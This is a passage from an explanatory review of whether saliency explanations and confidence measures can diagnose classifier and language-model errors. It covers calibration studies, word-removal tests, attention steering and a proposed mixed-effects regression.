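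These results need independent confirmation. The accuracies from 73.8 to 89.5 percent include the images used to train the classifiers. The paper also reports identical accuracy gaps and error margins for each parasite species in the full collection and in the held-out part. This is very unlikely for two different samples and may be a reporting mistake. Parasite size could also matter. Each method highlights a quarter of the picture, so a very small parasite can't overlap well with the highlighted area, and small parasites may also be harder to identify.

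For text, Ye and Durrett (2021) trained a simple classifier to predict whether a RoBERTa model's answers were correct (*Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*). It learnt from 500 examples with known answers. One version used only RoBERTa's probabilities and basic properties of the text, such as the types of words in it. Another also used LIME scores, such as the total weight RoBERTa gave to proper nouns in the question. The difference between their results shows what the explanations added. The table gives the percentage of RoBERTa's answers that each version correctly judged as right or wrong.

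| Dataset | RoBERTa's top probability only | Probabilities and text properties | LIME scores added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD-Adv | 62.6 | 63.6 | 70.3 |
| TriviaQA | 67.0 | 71.2 | 72.0 |
| HotpotQA | 63.1 | 64.7 | 65.7 |
| QNLI | 50.5 | 74.0 | 75.0 |
| MRPC | 57.0 | 71.8 | 73.6 |

The explanations added 6.7 points on SQuAD-Adv but only 0.8 to 1.8 points on the other datasets. SQuAD-Adv adds a misleading sentence to the end of each passage in a set of reading questions. The original passage still contains the answer, so a careful reader can find it, and a model misled by the extra sentence has relied on the wrong evidence. Explanations were therefore most useful where model failure was the most likely cause of errors. But the experimenters created that failure deliberately, and a classifier trained on SQuAD-Adv didn't work on the other question datasets, so the result doesn't show how many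 ordinary errors have the same cause.

The QNLI and MRPC results have a different weakness. Both tasks have two classes, so anyone who can tell whether the model's prediction is wrong also knows the correct label. The second classifier could score well on these tasks, or on film reviews, by learning the task without learning anything about why RoBERTa makes mistakes.

Researchers have also tried this with language models. *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (2022) used the factual accuracy of InstructGPT's written explanations to adjust the model's confidence, which improved its results. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models to detect whether an answer came from the prompt or from the model's memory. The risk of an error rose by 30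 to 70 percent when the model used the wrong source. But using the right source didn't guarantee a correct answer, just as highlighting "bombed" didn't lead the two networks to the right answer.

### Why confidence is an imperfect control

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) used confidence to choose which errors to examine, so that they could avoid borderline or ambiguous cases. They had trained RoBERTa-base to recognise toxic comments on news sites. Of 4,000 test comments, it wrongly flagged 118 as toxic and missed 120 toxic ones. The saliency scores were concentrated on one loaded word in the wrongly flagged comments, but were low and spread out in the toxic comments that the model missed.

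However, a comment can be ambiguous even when the model is confident. The dataset gives each comment a toxicity score, and Dhara and Sheth counted scores of 0.5 or more as toxic. A comment with a score of 0.49 has the gold label "non-toxic" but is about as borderline as possible, even if the model is 99 percent sure it's toxic. One of the wrongly flagged comments sarcastically says that "Lady" Hillary enjoys looking down on the "poor, deplorable masses", and some readers would probably agree with the model that it's toxic. Choosing errors with toxicity scores close to 0 or 1 would exclude ambiguous comments more directly.

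Selecting a model's most confident errors may even increase the share of wrong labels in the sample, because it is much the same search that Northcutt and colleagues used to find mislabelled film reviews. Their method, confident learning, flags texts on which a model confidently contradicts the recorded label.

A large language model's confidence can also be a poor guide to difficulty. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six leading models could match three answers to the ages of their authors. Three of the models did about as well as guessing but reported an average confidence of 73 to 88 percent. Claude Fable 5 was right 94 percent of the time but reported 67 percent confidence. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) adds that a model can repeat the same wrong answer with high probability, so asking it several times won't necessarily reveal the error.

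There are also several kinds of confidence, so two researchers who both "control for confidence" may be holding different things constant. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), Daw found that a model's stated confidence is a far better predictor of whether it will detect its own errors than the probabilities of its answer's tokens. A signal in the model's internal activity predicted which errors it could correct, while stated confidence and token probabilities did not. An error that the model can correct on its own is a good candidate for model failure, because the model evidently had the knowledge it needed.

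Finally, a model's confidence depends partly on the words it relied on. A classifier that gives too much weight to "superb" is more likely to misclassify a negative review containing that word, and more confident when it does. Comparing only predictions with equal confidence then removes some of the effect the researcher wants to measure. The small gain of 0.024 in the malaria study could therefore understate the connection between explanations and errors. A measure of difficulty from people who read the full text would avoid this problem, because the words the model relied on can't affect it.

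### Removing the words that led to the error

Researchers can go further than these comparisons by changing only what the model relies on and checking whether its answer improves. If the model answers correctly when they remove a highlighted word, but not when they remove a random one, the highlighted word contributed to the error.

This doesn't always mean that the model was wrong to use the word. In the invented review with the superb cast and flat script, removing "superb" lowers the positive logit from 2.0 to 0.8 and raises the negative one from 0.5 to 1.1, so the classifier switches to the correct label. But "superb" is real praise for the film, so removing it makes the review more negative, and readers would probably change their minds too.

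Researchers could check this by giving readers both versions of the review. If removing "superb" makes both the model and the readers more likely to choose "negative", the edit has changed the evidence. If removing "twice" changes the model's answer but not the readers', the model relied on a word that shouldn't have mattered, which would be much stronger evidence of model failure.

*Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models, with the model itself in place of the readers. On mathematics and algebra problems, the method measures how strongly each word influences the answer, prompts the model to identify words irrelevant to the problem, and suppresses the most influential of those. This consistently improved accuracy on both sets of problems. Other runs suppressed a random word, the most influential word overall, or the most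 influential word that the model labeled necessary. These comparisons matter because suppressing any word might change some answers by chance.

Mathematics problems usually have one correct answer, so an improvement on them is good evidence that the model had been distracted. The method would be harder to apply to film reviews, where the model could misidentify the irrelevant words for the same reasons that its prediction is wrong.

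Removing more words from a long text can also raise a model's support for the correct answer. In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024), Brandl and Eberle tested four language models on sentiment classification and on classifying news articles about forced labour. As they masked the most important words in the articles, the models' support for the correct answer first dropped and then partly recovered. Brandl and Eberle suggest that removing one influential phrase can change the meaning of the remaining evidence. Gradient-based methods also gave high scores to formatting, such as the invisible marker at the start of a text, which would be useless to a crowd worker. Brandl and Eberle asked the models for rationales only after correct answers, so their study doesn't show what happens when the models make mistakes.

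### Directing the model to better words

The opposite approach makes the model pay more attention to the words that people consider important. If most errors come from overlooking these words, this should correct many of them. The extra penalty in Ghaeini and colleagues' experiment did this during training. The table compares the ordinary network with the one trained with the penalty on two event datasets (ACE and ERE) and two datasets of sentences from children's books (CBT-NE and CBT-CN). On the children's book datasets, the network had to decide whether a sentence contained a missing word. Precision is the share of positive answers that were correct, and recall is the share of positive cases that the network found. All figures are percentages.

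| Dataset | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 74.4 → 76.9 | 66.0 → 70.1 | 77.5 → 76.1 |
| ERE | 83.1 → 84.0 | 85.0 → 85.8 | 86.6 → 87.3 |
| CBT-NE | 75.5 → 76.5 | 55.6 → 57.2 | 76.3 → 74.5 |
| CBT-CN | 77.3 → 77.7 | 47.4 → 48.3 | 39.0 → 38.9 |

The extra training eliminated about 10 percent of the errors on ACE and 2 to 5 percent on the other datasets. Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms, and on three datasets the network found slightly fewer of the positive cases. The drop in errors was modest, even though at least 98 percent of the marked words now had a positive gradient. This suggests that most of the errors were not caused by marked words counting in the wrong direction.

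The penalty required only that the marked words have a positive gradient, however small. When the researchers deleted these words from the ACE sentences, the share of events found fell by 33 percent for the ordinary network and 41 percent for the network trained with the penalty, so the latter relied on them only somewhat more. The ordinary network still found 52 percent of the events without them, probably because other words in the sentence also indicated an event.

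The training can also introduce errors that a net improvement doesn't show. Among the 23 printed sentences, the network with the extra penalty corrected three of the ordinary network's errors but made four new ones. A fair test would follow individual texts and include a third network trained with randomly marked words, because an extra penalty can change a network in ways unrelated to the chosen words.

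Some newer methods don't use human rationales. *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification* (2026) treats the quarter of words with the highest saliency scores as possibly misleading and replaces them during training. A high score doesn't show whether a word is misleading or relevant, so the method could also replace "dreadful" in a hostile review. Even if this training improves a classifier, it doesn't establish which of the classifier's errors came from relying on misleading words.

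Researchers can increase a large language model's attention to chosen words without retraining it. *Spotlight Your Instructions* (2025) measures how much of a model's attention goes to a passage the user has marked, and raises it if it is below a target. Models of different sizes then followed instructions significantly better. To diagnose a misclassified text, researchers could mark the human rationale and see whether the model switches to the gold label. None of these attention studies has done this.

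The experiment would need a comparison with other marked words of the same length, including words that support the wrong label. A model that follows any emphasis would switch to "negative" when "flat" is marked and back to "positive" when "superb" is marked. These switches would show that people can steer the model, not that it had weighed the review badly. *Spotlight Your Instructions* leaves the effect of emphasising unimportant or misleading passages to future work.

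If the answer doesn't change, attention may not have been the problem. *PRISM-Δ* (2026) adjusts both attention and values, because attention controls where information comes from, while values are the numbers that determine what information is passed on. A model might attend strongly to "watch" and still process it as praise, and more attention to the word would then make the error worse.

### Combining difficulty, correctness and word choice

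A regression could estimate the effect of difficulty and the effect of the model's word choice from the same data. It would use every vote separately instead of turning five votes into a single score. No study has yet fitted this model to saliency explanations of misclassified texts, so it is a proposal:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 W + \beta_2 M + \beta_3 D + \beta_4\,(W \times M) + \beta_5\,(W \times D) + u_{\text{text}} + v_{\text{worker}}$$

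p is the probability that a worker chooses the gold label. W is 1 if the worker saw salient words and 0 if they saw random words, and M is 1 if the model misclassified the text and 0 otherwise. D is the text's difficulty, for example the share of a separate group of readers who missed the gold label after reading the full text. The terms u and v allow for texts and workers that score unusually high or low. Bitew and colleagues used a simpler regression of this type, which allowed for differences between images but did not include difficulty.

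The coefficient β₄ separates the two causes by measuring how much the advantage of salient words changes from correctly classified texts to misclassified texts of the same difficulty. If it is clearly negative, the model's top words were less useful than the difficulty of the texts can explain. The coefficient β₅ accounts for the loss of this advantage in mixed reviews, which occurs even if the model weighs salient words well. The simple subtraction has no such term, so it counts this loss as model failure.

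D is 0 for a clear review and 1 for a mixed one. With the invented coefficients β₀ = −0.2, β₁ = 1.05, β₂ = 0, β₃ = −0.2, β₄ = −0.8 and β₅ = −0.85, the regression might predict the following chances that a worker chooses the gold label.

| Review | Random words | Salient words, model right | Salient words, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 45 percent | 70 percent | 51 percent |
| Mixed | 40 percent | 45 percent | 27 percent |

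Difficulty alone reduces the chance with salient words from 70 to 45 percent. The effect of β₄ is the difference between the last two columns in the same row. These columns would be identical if the model's choice of words had been as good for its errors as for its correct predictions.

The software should compute saliency for the gold label of every text. If it used the predicted label, accurate explanations of errors would lead people to the wrong class, which alone would make β₄ negative. Using the gold label favors the salient words over random ones, but it does so for both correctly classified and misclassified texts.

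The regression also needs a good measure of difficulty. If only a few people read each full text, D will be inaccurate, and β₄ will include some of the effect of difficulty. There must also be some easy texts among the misclassified ones and some hard texts among the correctly classified ones. AG News may have too few comparable texts, because people recognised far fewer of its misclassified items even from 40 words. Testing several models on every text would help, because the same text could then be a success for one model and an error for another.

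A β₄ close to zero wouldn't rule out model failure. A classifier can find the right words for the gold label and still give more weight to others, as Pythia-1B did when "AFP" outweighed the signs of a basketball game. Full-text readers would find such an item easy, which would show that the model had failed.

Much of the data for this regression already exists. Lu and colleagues collected about 80,000 votes on 400 texts, half of which were misclassified. Having ten people read each text in full would add 4,000 votes and provide the missing measure of difficulty.
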